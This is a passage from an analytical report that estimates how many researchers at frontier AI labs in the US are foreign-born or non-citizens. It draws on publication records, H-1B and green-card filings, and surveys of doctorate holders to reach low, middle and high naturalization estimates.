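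Same-name errors are another problem. Zegart and Johnston's list of US institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a cancer center in Houston. A few DeepSeek researchers may have worked in medicine, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex has merged some of them with other scientists of the same name. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his business in China. Errors like these would make the team look more international than it is.

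An author list can also include people outside research. In the report on DeepSeek's V3 model, 148 of the 197 contributors worked only in research and engineering. The rest, about a quarter of the list, worked at least partly in data annotation, business or compliance, and so would fall wholly or partly outside the definition of research staff.

The method would need a significant change to work on an American lab. OpenAlex has no record of a person until they publish. A student from Mumbai who publishes her first paper during a doctorate at Stanford would have only American affiliations, as would a classmate from Ohio. Publication records are reasonably good at showing whether a Chinese researcher has ever worked abroad, but they would miss many of the immigrants at OpenAI or Anthropic. An analyst would have to find their first degrees in CVs and professional profiles, and would also have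 to sort Google DeepMind's authors by office.

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 265 authors listed on OpenAI's o1 report, but only to compare citations. The median OpenAI author had 338 citations, compared with 249 for DeepSeek. They published no breakdown of the OpenAI group by country. The Economist's figure for Chinese degrees among GPT-5's contributors is a rare one for an American model team, and it covers only one country. No comparable breakdown of the people behind Gemini, Llama or Claude appears to be public. No published study seems to use professional profiles to estimate the foreign-born share of a frontier lab's research staff.

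### Why surnames are a poor substitute

Guessing nationality from names instead of career histories counts many Americans as foreign. For example, it would count Alexandr Wang as Chinese. MacroPolo's surname check found an error rate of roughly one in eight, but it included people working in China. The rate is probably higher among people who work in the United States, where many people with Chinese or Indian surnames are the children or grandchildren of immigrants.

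Counting by surname also misses immigrants whose names sound American, such as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Because the method overcounts Asian immigrants and undercounts those from Britain, Canada and Australia, its total could be roughly correct even if its breakdown by country is badly wrong. Fry and Glennon used software that infers nationality from names, but only for the academic advisors in their study and only as a check on results based on first degrees.

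### Where new AI doctorates went to work

Fry and Glennon's National Bureau of Economic Research working paper has the best data on hiring by particular companies. They used career histories that CSET collected for 1,757 people who completed AI-related doctorates at 20 leading US universities between 2014 and 2018. They counted anyone with a first degree from outside the United States as an immigrant. By that measure, 52 percent of the graduates were immigrants, including 20 percent from China and 8 percent from India.

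They also surveyed the graduates about their country of origin, so the first-degree proxy can be tested. Among those who replied, the proxy correctly classified 98 percent of the natives but only 81 percent of the immigrants. The other 19 percent of immigrants had come to the United States by the time they started college.

These rates give estimates of the two unknowns in the earlier conversion from first degree to birthplace: *a*, the foreign-born fraction of people with a US first degree, and *b*, the fraction of natives among people with a foreign one. If the survey rates hold for all the graduates and country of origin means birthplace, then every 1,000 graduates divide as follows:

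| | Foreign first degree | US first degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 515 | 121 | 636 |
| Natives | 7 | 357 | 364 |
| Total | 522 | 478 | 1,000 |

So *a* is 121 out of 478, or about 25 percent, and *b* is 7 out of 522, or a little over 1 percent. If the same fractions apply to the US-based NeurIPS authors of 2025, about 73 percent of them are foreign-born, compared with the 65.5 percent who have a foreign first degree.

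Only about 220 of the graduates replied, or 14 percent, so the true share could plausibly be from 74 to 88 percent rather than 81. That would put the foreign-born share of the conference authors between 70 and 78 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, since the people who replied may not be typical and not all NeurIPS authors graduated from top American universities. Still, the survey supports the view that counts of first degrees understate the foreign-born share.

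Fry and Glennon also list the most common first employers. The last column of the table below converts their figures to birthplace using the same values of *a* and *b*.

| First employer | Graduates hired | Foreign first degree | First degree in a low- or middle-income Asian country | Estimated foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | 68% | 45% | 75% |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 66 | 67% | 55% | 74% |
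| Microsoft | 55 | 64% | 38% | 72% |
| Amazon | 40 | 75% | 53% | 80% |
| Apple | 23 | 78% | 30% | 82% |
| IBM | 21 | 48% | 24% | 60% |
| All 1,757 graduates | | 52% | 30% | 64% |

Nearly all of the graduates in the Asian column came from China or India. The margin of error is about 8 points for Google's foreign-educated share and 11 points for Facebook's, so the difference between the two companies is not meaningful. But both shares are well above the 52 percent for all graduates.

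The pattern also holds for a broader group of 22 employers that Fry and Glennon call top AI firms. Of the graduates from low- and middle-income Asian countries, 51 percent took their first job at one of these firms, compared with 38 percent of other immigrants and 26 percent of natives. Immigrants therefore made up about 66 percent of the graduates these firms hired. Part of the gap remained after Fry and Glennon controlled for university, department, earlier publications and previous industry work.

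Visas are one likely reason. A foreign graduate has a limited period of work authorization after finishing a degree, and a large company can usually sponsor a longer-term visa. One former student told Fry and Glennon that a postdoctoral position was "much riskier" for international students, because it could use up that period. Immigrants in the sample were also more likely to have had industry internships, which often led to jobs.

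This is evidence against the idea that companies hire fewer foreign researchers than one would expect from the academic pool. The GPT-5 figure supported that idea. With the same conversion, the rough estimate that 55 percent of that model's contributors were foreign-educated would mean about 66 percent were foreign-born, compared with 75 percent of Google's hires. The GPT-5 figure describes a current frontier team, but it measures only Chinese degrees and depends on a large assumption about everyone else. Fry and Glennon's data cover every country, but they are older and describe whole companies, so a graduate who joined Google in 2016 might have worked on advertising.

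The 22 firms also don't correspond to today's frontier labs. Fry and Glennon chose them from stock market leaders and 2018 rankings of good employers, so the group includes Disney and Wells Fargo but not OpenAI. Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. Everyone in the sample has a US doctorate. This excludes researchers who trained entirely abroad, which lowers the foreign share, and engineers who went to work straight after college, which may raise it.

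The graduates' current immigration status is also unknown. More than 90 percent of them stayed in the United States after their doctorates, and they have had eight to twelve years to get a green card or become citizens.

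## What visa and green-card records show

Government records can fill in a little of what the career histories leave out. A company needs approval from two federal agencies to employ someone on an H-1B visa, and both publish files that name the company. Unlike a foreign birthplace or degree, needing an H-1B means that a worker is certainly not a US citizen at the time.

The company first asks the Department of Labor to certify an application listing the job, the workplace and the pay. It then petitions U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to approve a particular worker. If it later sponsors that worker for a green card, it often needs a second Labor Department approval, called a permanent labor certification (PERM).

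| Record | What one record means | What it can double-count | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B labor certification | A company may petition for one or more workers in a stated job | Renewals, transfers and jobs that nobody ends up filling | Staff on O-1 visas or student work permits, green-card holders, citizens |
| H-1B approval | A company may employ a particular worker on an H-1B | Extensions and amendments for the same worker | The same groups |
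| Permanent labor certification | A company may go on to sponsor a worker for a green card | Workers who start again with a new employer | Anyone who takes another route to a green card or has not yet started |

### Labor Department certifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both sought many more H-1B workers in early 2026 than a year earlier. Business Today (2026), relaying counts by Business Insider, reported that Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March) to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. Meta's fell by 3 percent and Google's by 64 percent; Google was laying off staff in some teams at the time. The comparison covered seven companies but not xAI.

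Other tallies of the Labor Department's files broadly fit Anthropic's numbers. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC*, a commercial count, lists 2 applications in 2021, 2 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at Anthropic, PBC* lists only 50 for 2026, fewer than Business Insider found in a single quarter, so it probably covers only part of the year.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total workforce grew about 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. A company growing that fast would file many more applications even if the mix of its recruits stayed the same, so the increase in applications doesn't mean that the foreign share of its staff rose.

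Many of the jobs are not in research. Of the 50 applications in the America by Numbers tally, 11 were for sales engineers, human resources specialists and financial analysts. At most three were for "computer and information research scientists", the official category that sounds most like a lab researcher, though some of the 21 software developers may well train models. *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026), from the National Foundation for American Policy, found that more than 80 percent of certifications for new H-1B petitions at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple were in occupations connected to AI. That group is also much wider than research staff, since software developers alone made up 60 percent of the five companies' certifications.

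Certifications also greatly outnumber workers. WBAP's *New DOL Data* (2026) gives 830,710 certified positions for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Congress limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, and the National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) counts 291,542 approvals for continuing employment in fiscal 2025. Nine months of certifications therefore exceeded twice a typical year's approvals in those two categories. Some employers evidently request far more positions than they will fill. The Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* includes 41,289 positions for occupational therapists, enough to use up nearly half of the annual limit.

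The number of applications also varies with the time of year. An employer can apply for certification at most six months before a job starts, and workers chosen in the annual H-1B lottery generally start on October 1, so employers mostly apply for them from April onwards. Percentages in the Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q2* imply about 472,000 certified positions in the first half of the fiscal year, which ended in March, or an average of 236,000 a quarter. Another 359,000 were certified between April and June. The January-to-March figures for OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably reflect renewals and people hired from other US employers more than new entrants from the lottery.

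### H-1B approvals

USCIS publishes its decisions by company in the H-1B Employer Data Hub. Approvals track individual workers more closely than certifications do, because each approval concerns a particular worker. But USCIS's *Understanding Our H-1B Employer Data Hub* (2019) explains that the hub includes only the agency's first decision on each petition, so an approval stays in the count even if USCIS later revokes it. A company with several addresses appears in several rows, which an analyst has to add together. The address listed is the company's mailing address, which may not be where the person works.

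The hub divides approvals into "initial" and "continuing". A change of employer counts as continuing, so a company's continuing approvals can include new hires as well as existing staff. If a researcher on an H-1B leaves Google for Anthropic, she appears as a continuing approval for Anthropic. A researcher who stays at Google and extends her stay in the US also appears as a continuing approval, for Google.

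The mix of existing staff and new hires among continuing approvals depends on the company. Federal data suggest that most of Microsoft's H-1B approvals were for people it already employed (Tilo, 2026, *Two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff*). At a young lab that recruits heavily from its rivals, continuing approvals could be mostly for new hires. Counting only initial approvals would miss those people, while counting both kinds can include the same person more than once.

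The large companies' totals are in the thousands. Dallas Express lists 6,294 approved beneficiaries at Meta in fiscal 2025, second to Amazon. Google ranked fifth, behind Tata Consultancy Services with 6,133, so Google had at most 6,133. These totals cover every part of each company, so they can't be used to estimate the non-citizen share of Google DeepMind's US researchers, who are counted together with people working on search, advertising and cloud computing.

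### Anthropic's 219 approvals

Anthropic is a better test case because almost everything it does is related to its models. Citing USCIS data, Rahman reported that 219 people had H-1B approvals through Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. The company's S-1 prospectus does not attach a staff number to its warning about visas, but it does give a total headcount, which EconoTimes reports as about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Dividing one by the other gives:

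219 / 5,300 ≈ 0.041

The result is about 4 percent. Among US-based conference authors and the AI PhDs Google hired, the foreign-born share was between two-thirds and three-quarters. Naturalized citizens and non-research staff account for some of the difference, but most non-citizens can also work at a lab without the lab ever filing an H-1B petition for them.

Prominent researchers can come on an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no lottery. Canadians and Mexicans in many professions can use the TN visa, created under a trade agreement. Foreign students who finish a technical degree in the United States can usually work for up to three years on student status. This student route could be especially important at Anthropic. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82 percent of its current staff joined after that. Foreign graduates it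 has hired straight from university since then may not have needed an H-1B yet.

Green-card holders don't need a work visa, so they are also missing from the records, even though a classified project would have to exclude them too. Naturalized citizens are missing as well, but that doesn't affect the non-citizen share.

The headcount also includes staff abroad and people outside research. If all 219 people worked in a US research group of 1,000, they would make up 22 percent of it. The actual group may be larger or smaller than 1,000, and some of the 219 certainly work elsewhere in the company.

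Non-citizens could make up less than 4 percent of Anthropic's current staff. Some of the 219 people counted have probably left. Others may never have arrived, since an approved petition does not always lead to a visa, according to Princeton University's catalogue entry for Bloomberg's *2024-h1b-immigration-data*. The total may also count people twice if Anthropic has extended or amended their approval.

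Repeat approvals are probably the smallest of these problems. An H-1B approval usually lasts up to three years, and Ellis found only 14 Anthropic applications from 2021 to 2023, so few extensions would have come due by 2026. Departures could matter more. If, for example, 15 of the 219 approvals were repeats and 40 of the remaining 204 people have left or never came, 164 would still work at Anthropic, or 3.1 percent of the staff.

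Anthropic has employed at least 5,300 people in its history. If the USCIS count is complete, no more than about 4 percent of them got an H-1B approval through the company. That percentage measures only how much Anthropic has used one visa program, and it is compatible with a very wide range of non-citizen shares.

### Permanent labor certifications

To get a permanent labor certification, an employer normally has to advertise the job and show that it found no qualified and willing US worker. The person it wants to sponsor is often already doing the job on a temporary visa, so a certification is good evidence that a lab employs a non-citizen who intends to stay. It does not show that the person has a green card, which can take many years for people from countries with long queues.

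Ellis lists no labor certification applications by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025 and concludes that the company does not sponsor green cards. That does not follow, because researchers with a strong record can apply in categories that require no labor certification, and some can apply without an employer. These routes suit the people a frontier lab is most likely to hire. Others get a green card through marriage or family.

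OpenAI has used the process, and the public evidence of how often comes from a dispute with the Department of Justice. In *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the department announced a $3.2 million settlement over claims that OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig had favored workers on temporary visas. The *Settlement Agreement*, signed in August 2026, concerns five OpenAI job advertisements between June 2023 and April 2025 and one by Statsig. The department found that the companies had made US workers apply for these jobs by mail, although they took applications for other jobs online. OpenAI denies the allegations.

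Five advertisements in almost two years would be very few for a company of OpenAI's size, but these are only the ones in dispute, and the agreement does not give the number of workers involved. Better figures may exist from early 2027, because OpenAI must list the positions for which it filed a permanent labor application in a report every six months for three years. The agreement does not require anyone to publish these reports.

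### Policy changes that distort the counts

Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are risky because the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on some H-1B petitions in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the fee applied to new applicants, not to renewals or current visa holders. That gave employers a reason to recruit people who already had an H-1B at another company, which would mean more continuing approvals and fewer initial ones.

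A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the government appealed, and court orders were still blocking collection in late October. The administration has separately proposed a fee of $103,265.

Fortune (2026) reported that employers submitted 211,600 eligible entries to the H-1B lottery for fiscal 2027, down from 343,981 the year before. Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) describes much better odds under a new system that favors the highest-paid workers. Frontier labs pay extremely well, so their H-1B approvals could rise simply because more of their candidates are selected.

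This may affect later counts, but it can't explain much of the growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between January and March 2026, because that growth came before employers could apply for certifications for that year's lottery winners. Despite the fee, some of the 30 most valuable US startups were hiring more H-1B workers than before, according to a PitchBook analysis of federal data in *Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026).

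Green-card filings are distorted in a different way. Rahman reports that the administration suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the permanent labor certification program. A suspended company's new filings would drop sharply even if it kept every foreign employee. Some of those employees would then stay on temporary visas longer, and each extension would add to the company's H-1B approvals without adding to its staff.

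In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its political activity and public positions on AI could lead to targeted visa actions. EconoTimes notes that the same warning mentions unfavorable treatment in security clearances. Anthropic also warns that policies restricting the movement of skilled workers "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". Companies use this part of a prospectus to list possible risks, and Anthropic described no actual visa case involving an employee. The warnings show that it considers foreign staff important to its business, but they don't indicate how many it employs.

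### Nationality by employer

National figures on H-1B nationality are a poor guide to the frontier labs, because they probably put the two largest foreign groups in the wrong order. The Hoover Institution found that 67 percent of approved petitions in the fiscal 2021–24 data were for people born in India and 15 percent for people born in China. Among US-based NeurIPS authors in 2025, about 36 percent had a first degree from China and at most 12 percent had one from India. The H-1B total includes the large outsourcing companies, which employ many Indian programmers and do little AI research.

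The Labor Department's H-1B files show a worker's nationality only when the visa class is limited to certain countries. For example, an Anthropic record reproduced in H1B Salary Data's *Finance & Strategy at Anthropic, PBC $153,000* lists the visa class "H-1B1 Singapore", which is open only to citizens of Singapore. Ordinary H-1B records don't indicate nationality. The department's older files on permanent labor certifications are more useful because they list both the worker's country of citizenship and the employer.

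The most detailed records became public through a lawsuit. Bloomberg's reporters sued USCIS after it failed to respond to seven requests for the data underlying its public portal. They describe the portal's information as "threadbare" in *Investigating how loopholes and middlemen are breaking America’s H-1B visa system*, published by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. The files released cover the H-1B lotteries for fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to the Hoover Institution's *H-1B Worker Geography*. Baselight's copy has separate columns for country of birth and country of nationality. The files also list the employer and, where a petition followed, the job title, salary and field of study.

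A breakdown by employer is therefore possible, but only for people who entered the lottery in those years. The last of these lotteries took place in 2023, before most of Anthropic's current staff joined, and the files leave out people who moved to a lab with an H-1B they already had. Several companies could also enter the same person, so an analyst would have to remove duplicates. Ellis counts only 69 H-1B applications of any kind by Anthropic from 2021 to 2024, too few for a reliable split by country. Google and Meta made far more, and an analyst could use the job titles to separate research scientists from other staff, though nobody appears to have published that count.

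## How many foreign-born researchers have become citizens

Visa records leave out green-card holders and naturalized citizens, so the naturalized fraction, n, has to come from surveys that ask about citizenship. The federal government runs several such surveys of scientists in general, but none of frontier lab staff, so the national figures need adjusting for the age and origins of people at the labs.

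### From student visa to citizenship

A foreigner who comes to the United States for a doctorate usually spends five or six years on a student visa and can then work for up to three years on student status. During that time, an employer can enter the graduate in the H-1B lottery or petition for an O-1. An H-1B normally runs out after six years, although its holder can extend it while waiting for a green card. On either visa, the researcher or the employer has to apply separately for a green card.

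Citizenship generally requires at least five years with a green card, according to the Migration Policy Institute, and years on a student or work visa do not count. People married to a US citizen can qualify after three years. This route accounted for 15.6 percent of naturalizations in fiscal 2023, according to Newsweek's *US Gives 100,000 Migrants Citizenship*.

Most people take longer than the minimum to naturalize. Rediff's *Indians' Share In US Naturalisation Hits 9-Year Low* (2026) reports that people who naturalized in fiscal 2024 had held a green card for a median of 7.5 years. Indians were faster, with a median of 5.9 years in slightly earlier figures reported in Korea Daily's *Green card holders wait median 7 years for citizenship, USCIS report finds*. The median for everyone born in Asia was six years in fiscal 2020, according to *Fiscal Year 2020 U.S. Naturalizations Annual Flow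 Report* (Long, 2021). Europeans were slower, with a median of nine years in fiscal 2015, according to the Department of Homeland Security.

These medians leave out everyone who has not naturalized. The Congressional Research Service's *Naturalization* reports that an estimated 9.2 million of the 12.9 million green-card holders in January 2022 already met the age and residence requirements for citizenship. Some were presumably waiting for a decision, but many had not applied. Johanan Rivera, who has family in Mexico, applied only in February 2025, after 15 years in the United States. He told NPR that he had worried about losing his "Mexicanness" and that the change of administration had pushed him to apply.

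The wait for the green card varies more. The law limits how many green cards can go each year to people born in any one country, so a Canadian citizen born in Chengdu joins the Chinese queue. USAFacts says applicants from high-demand countries such as India and China can wait decades.

Few people with US doctorates seem to wait that long. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics*, 88 percent of the foreign-born who had finished a doctorate six to ten years earlier were citizens or green-card holders. Researchers with strong records can use green-card categories with shorter queues. The 88 percent covers only people who were in the country in 2023, and some of those with the longest waits had probably given up and left.

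No official figure appears to cover the whole path from arrival to citizenship. The ranges below are rough assumptions for someone who comes for a six-year doctorate and naturalizes at about the usual speed.

| Born in | Green card, years after arrival | Citizenship, years after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Canada or Western Europe | 7–10 | 13–19 |
| China | 9–13 | 15–19 |
| India | 9–20 or more | 15–26 or more |

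Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, took 15 years to become a citizen, which is at the fast end for researchers from China. A researcher hired directly from Paris or Toronto skips the student years and could become a citizen seven or eight years after arriving.

### What the surveys of scientists found

The figure of 88 percent comes from the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which the National Science Foundation's statistics center runs every two years. The center asks people with US doctorates in science, engineering and health whether they are citizens by birth, naturalized citizens, permanent residents or temporary residents. The latest results cover people living and working in the United States in February 2023. The center breaks these results down by subject in *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*.

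The table shows the foreign-born only. The first column of percentages is n.

| Foreign-born holders of US doctorates, 2023 | Naturalized | Green card | Temporary visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 27% | 11% |
| *Age* | | | |
| Under 35 | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 35–39 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 40–44 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| 45 and over | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| *Years since doctorate* | | | |
| 5 or fewer | 18% | 37% | 45% |
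| 6–10 | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| 11–15 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 16 or more | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| *Field of doctorate* | | | |
| Computer science | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Electrical and computer engineering | 58% | 30% | 11% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 56% | 29% | 16% |
| *Region of birth* | | | |
| Asia | 58% | 30% | 13% |
| Europe | 71% | 23% | 7% |

Half of foreign-born computer science PhDs had naturalized, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The share is lower than for all fields together, probably in part because more of the field's graduates are recent. Time since the doctorate matters far more than subject. The naturalized share rises from 18 percent in the first five years to 67 percent after 11 to 15 years. At six to ten years, green-card holders are the largest group.

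Counting by current job instead of degree gives almost the same result. In *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status*, from the same survey, 51 percent of foreign-born computer and information scientists outside teaching had naturalized, as had 58 percent of foreign-born computer science teachers at universities.

### Citizens who arrived as children

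Eighteen percent of recent foreign-born graduates were already citizens. Most of them must have come to the US before starting their doctorates, many as children. Someone who comes for a doctorate can hardly naturalize within five years of finishing it, because that would normally require a green card by graduation. In Fry and Glennon's survey of AI-related PhDs, 19 percent of immigrants had arrived by the time they started college. That group probably overlaps a good deal with the 18 percent who were citizens, though a student who arrives at eighteen may still be on a visa when she gets her doctorate.

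The right value of n therefore depends on how the foreign-born share was measured. Counts based on where researchers earned their first degree mostly miss childhood immigrants, so n is probably close to zero among recent graduates with a foreign first degree. The 18 percent figure fits only a count by birthplace, such as the estimate that 73 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors are foreign-born. Combining it with the 65.5 percent who have a foreign first degree would count many childhood immigrants twice, once as US-born and again as naturalized.

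### Broader surveys and country of birth

The doctorate survey misses anyone without a US doctorate. A separate survey of college graduates includes people with US or foreign bachelor's and master's degrees. The center's *Employed college graduates, by place of birth, level of highest degree* lists 1,447,000 foreign-born computer and mathematical scientists in 2023. Its *Full-time employed college graduates, by sex, major occupation, age, ethnicity, race* lists 593,000 non-citizens in those jobs. At least 41 percent of the foreign-born were therefore non-citizens, so n, the share who were citizens, was at most 59 percent. The true citizen share is a little lower because the count of non-citizens leaves out part-time workers. The center plans to release new data from this survey in January 2027.

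Neither survey's published tables give citizenship by individual country. *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers, by selected region, country, or economy* (2026) does, using census data, but it covers everyone aged 25 to 75 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs, including nurses and electricians as well as programmers.

The table also includes people born abroad to American parents, which makes a surprising difference for Germany. Of the 151,403 German-born workers, 62 percent were US citizens at birth, and many of them are presumably the children of American soldiers. Leaving this group out for every country gives:

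| Country of birth | Naturalized share of STEM workers, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 30% |
| India | 40% |
| Canada | 50% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 51% |
| Germany | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 60% |
| South Korea | 68% |
| Iran | 73% |
| Taiwan | 76% |

India's low figure fits its long green-card queue, but queues don't explain all the differences in the table. Canadians have no comparable queue, yet they are no more likely than the Chinese to have naturalized, and the Japanese are the least likely of all. Many people from rich countries seem either to be content with a green card or to expect to go home. The figures also depend on when people came. A country whose emigrants mostly arrived in the 1980s will have a high naturalized share even if its queue is long today.

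The census data by industry are close to the figures for computer scientists. In the information sector, which includes software publishers and web companies, 48 percent of foreign-born workers have become citizens, not counting people who were American at birth (*STEM workforce and the educational attainment, citizenship status, and country or economy*, 2026).

### How many foreign graduates stay

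The surveys count only people still in the United States. If 100 foreign students finish a doctorate and ten years later 76 remain, of whom 30 are citizens, then n, the share who are citizens, is 30 out of 76, or 39 percent. The 24 who left don't count, because they can't be on the staff of a lab's US offices.

The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that 76 percent of people who earned US doctorates in computer and mathematical sciences on temporary visas between 2012 and 2014 were living in the United States in 2023. For the 2017–19 graduates, the share was 75 percent. The previous edition, *The STEM Labor Force*, put the ten-year rate at 63 percent in 2021. The two editions cover different graduating classes, but sampling error probably explains some of the 13-point difference.

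Stay rates differ widely by citizenship. Across all science and engineering fields, the ten-year rate was 96 percent for Iranians, 85 percent for Chinese, 75 percent for Indians, 62 percent for Canadians, 57 percent for Europeans and 45 percent for South Koreans. If a graduating class had equal numbers of Chinese and Europeans, 60 percent of those who remained ten years later would be Chinese. Over time, departures raise the share of the foreign-born workforce that comes from China and India, whose citizens face long queues.

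*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used publications instead of surveys. It linked US doctoral dissertations to the graduates' later papers and treated a foreign affiliation as a sign that the graduate had moved. About 10 percent of graduates had left the US within five years and 25 percent within 15. For AI-related dissertations, the 15-year rate was between 20 and 30 percent.

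These rates include American graduates, who make up more than half of the total. If everyone who left was a foreign national, about three-quarters of foreign graduates were still in the country after five years and about half after 15 years. The five-year figure is close to the survey's. Some of the people who left were Americans, so the true stay rates for foreign graduates are higher. The method requires at least five publications, so it could miss someone who joined a lab and stopped publishing.

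### Why lab staff probably differ from the averages

Frontier labs do not publish the ages of their staff, but their researchers are probably younger than the average doctorate holder. More than half of the foreign-born people in the doctorate survey were 45 or older, and that group accounts for most of the naturalized citizens.

The value of n depends on when people arrived in the United States and when they got their green cards. Recent hiring is less reliable evidence, because a new employee may have come from a rival lab after many years in the country.

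Origin also makes only a small difference. More than half of the US-based NeurIPS authors with foreign first degrees earned them in China, but about 70 percent of the doctorate survey's foreign-born respondents were also born in Asia. Of those Asian-born respondents, 58 percent have naturalized, only three points below the overall figure. The difference would be larger at a lab with many recent arrivals from India.

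The survey also leaves out researchers who trained entirely abroad. Someone who finishes a doctorate in Zurich at 28 and moves to San Francisco at 32 will usually have spent less time in the US than a colleague of the same age who came for graduate school. A lab that recruits heavily from Europe will therefore have a lower share of foreign-born researchers who have become citizens (n) than the survey figure for the same age group.

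The difference is reversed for senior researchers. The AI-related PhDs whom Fry and Glennon studied are now eight to 12 years past the doctorate. In the survey, the share who are citizens is 37 percent in the early part of that range and 67 percent in the later part, which suggests that roughly half of the immigrants who stayed have naturalized. Most of the famous researchers in the CSET study were over 45, and 83 percent of foreign-born doctorate holders in that age group are citizens.

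### A worked example with 100 researchers

Suppose a lab has 100 foreign-born researchers, of whom half were born in China and 40 came to the United States less than eight years ago. The numbers in the table are invented, but the naturalized shares in the lower rows roughly match those in the doctorate survey. The last row of arrivals includes people who came as children.

| Years since arrival | China | India | Canada and Western Europe | Elsewhere | All |
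|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 40 |
| 8–14 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 35 |
| 15 or more | 9 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 18 of 25 |
| All | 13 of 50 | 2 of 15 | 5 of 18 | 6 of 17 | 26 of 100 |

Twenty-six of the 100 have naturalized, so n is 26 percent. With the same naturalized share in each row, n would fall to 14 percent if 60 people were in the newest group, 30 in the middle and 10 in the oldest. It would rise to 50 percent if those numbers were 10, 30 and 60.

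Changing the mix of countries has a smaller effect. Replacing 25 of the Chinese researchers with Indian researchers, using each country's overall rate, lowers n by only about three points. Knowing when a real lab's researchers arrived would narrow the estimate more than knowing where they came from.

### Recent naturalization and the slowdown of 2026

Some of the citizens in such a lab will have naturalized only in the last few years. These statistics have no standard definition of "recent naturalization", but five years is a convenient cutoff because the doctorate survey groups people into five-year bands.

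No published source appears to measure recent naturalization among AI researchers. The doctorate survey's tables show whether people have naturalized but not when. The government counted 818,500 new citizens in fiscal 2024, with a median age of 42, according to the National Partnership for New Americans (2026), but its annual totals are not broken down by employer. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks for the year of naturalization, so an analyst could tabulate it by country of birth for people in computer occupations, but not by employer.

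The doctorate survey allows a rough estimate of how many of the citizens naturalized recently. In the survey, 37 percent of graduates are citizens six to ten years after the doctorate, and 67 percent are citizens after 11 to 15 years. If each group of graduates follows the same course as the one before it, about 30 of those 67 points, or 45 percent of the citizens in the later band, would have naturalized within the previous five years. About half of the citizens in the earlier band would have done so.

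After the survey, monthly naturalization approvals rose to a record 88,488 in early 2025 and then fell to 32,862 by January 2026, according to NPR's *2025 was one of most volatile years ever for U.S. naturalizations* (2026). Over the same period, the government introduced a harder civics test and neighborhood investigations. It also paused decisions for people from 39 countries, including Iran but not China or India. Applications jumped to 169,159 in October 2025 and dropped to 41,478 the next month.

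The New Americans Campaign (2026), which helps immigrants apply for citizenship, found that denials rose by almost 15 percent in 2025 and expected much longer waits in 2026. More than 840,000 people still naturalized in 2025, so the slowdown had little effect on that year's total.

The effect on n is probably still small. Between the survey's first three bands, n rises by about four to six percentage points a year. If approvals ran at half the normal rate throughout 2026, n would end the year two or three points lower than it otherwise would. A slowdown lasting several years would matter much more, especially for the large group of researchers who already have green cards and are waiting to qualify for citizenship.

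### Low, middle and high values

A low estimate of 15 percent fits a lab where most of the foreign-born researchers are under 35 or came to the country recently. It matches the survey's figure for people under 35 and is close to the 18 percent for those within five years of a doctorate. The citizen share could be even lower at a lab that hired mainly from abroad.

The middle estimate is that 30 percent of foreign-born lab researchers have become citizens, and it depends on a guess about how old they are. The survey's rates by age give 26 percent if 60 percent of the foreign-born staff are under 35, 25 percent are 35 to 39, 10 percent are 40 to 44 and the rest are older. A similar calculation using years since the doctorate gives about 35 percent if half the staff are within five years of it, 30 percent are six to ten years past it, 15 percent are 11 to 15 years past it and the rest are further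 along.

The high value, 50 percent, is based on the assumption that lab staff resemble foreign-born computer science PhDs nationwide. The figures for people who work as computer scientists and for the information sector are within two percentage points of that value.

| n | Of 100 foreign-born researchers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 15% | 15 citizens, 85 non-citizens | Doctorate holders under 35 |
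| Middle: 30% | 30 citizens, 70 non-citizens | Survey rates weighted towards younger staff |
| High: 50% | 50 citizens, 50 non-citizens | All computer science doctorates |

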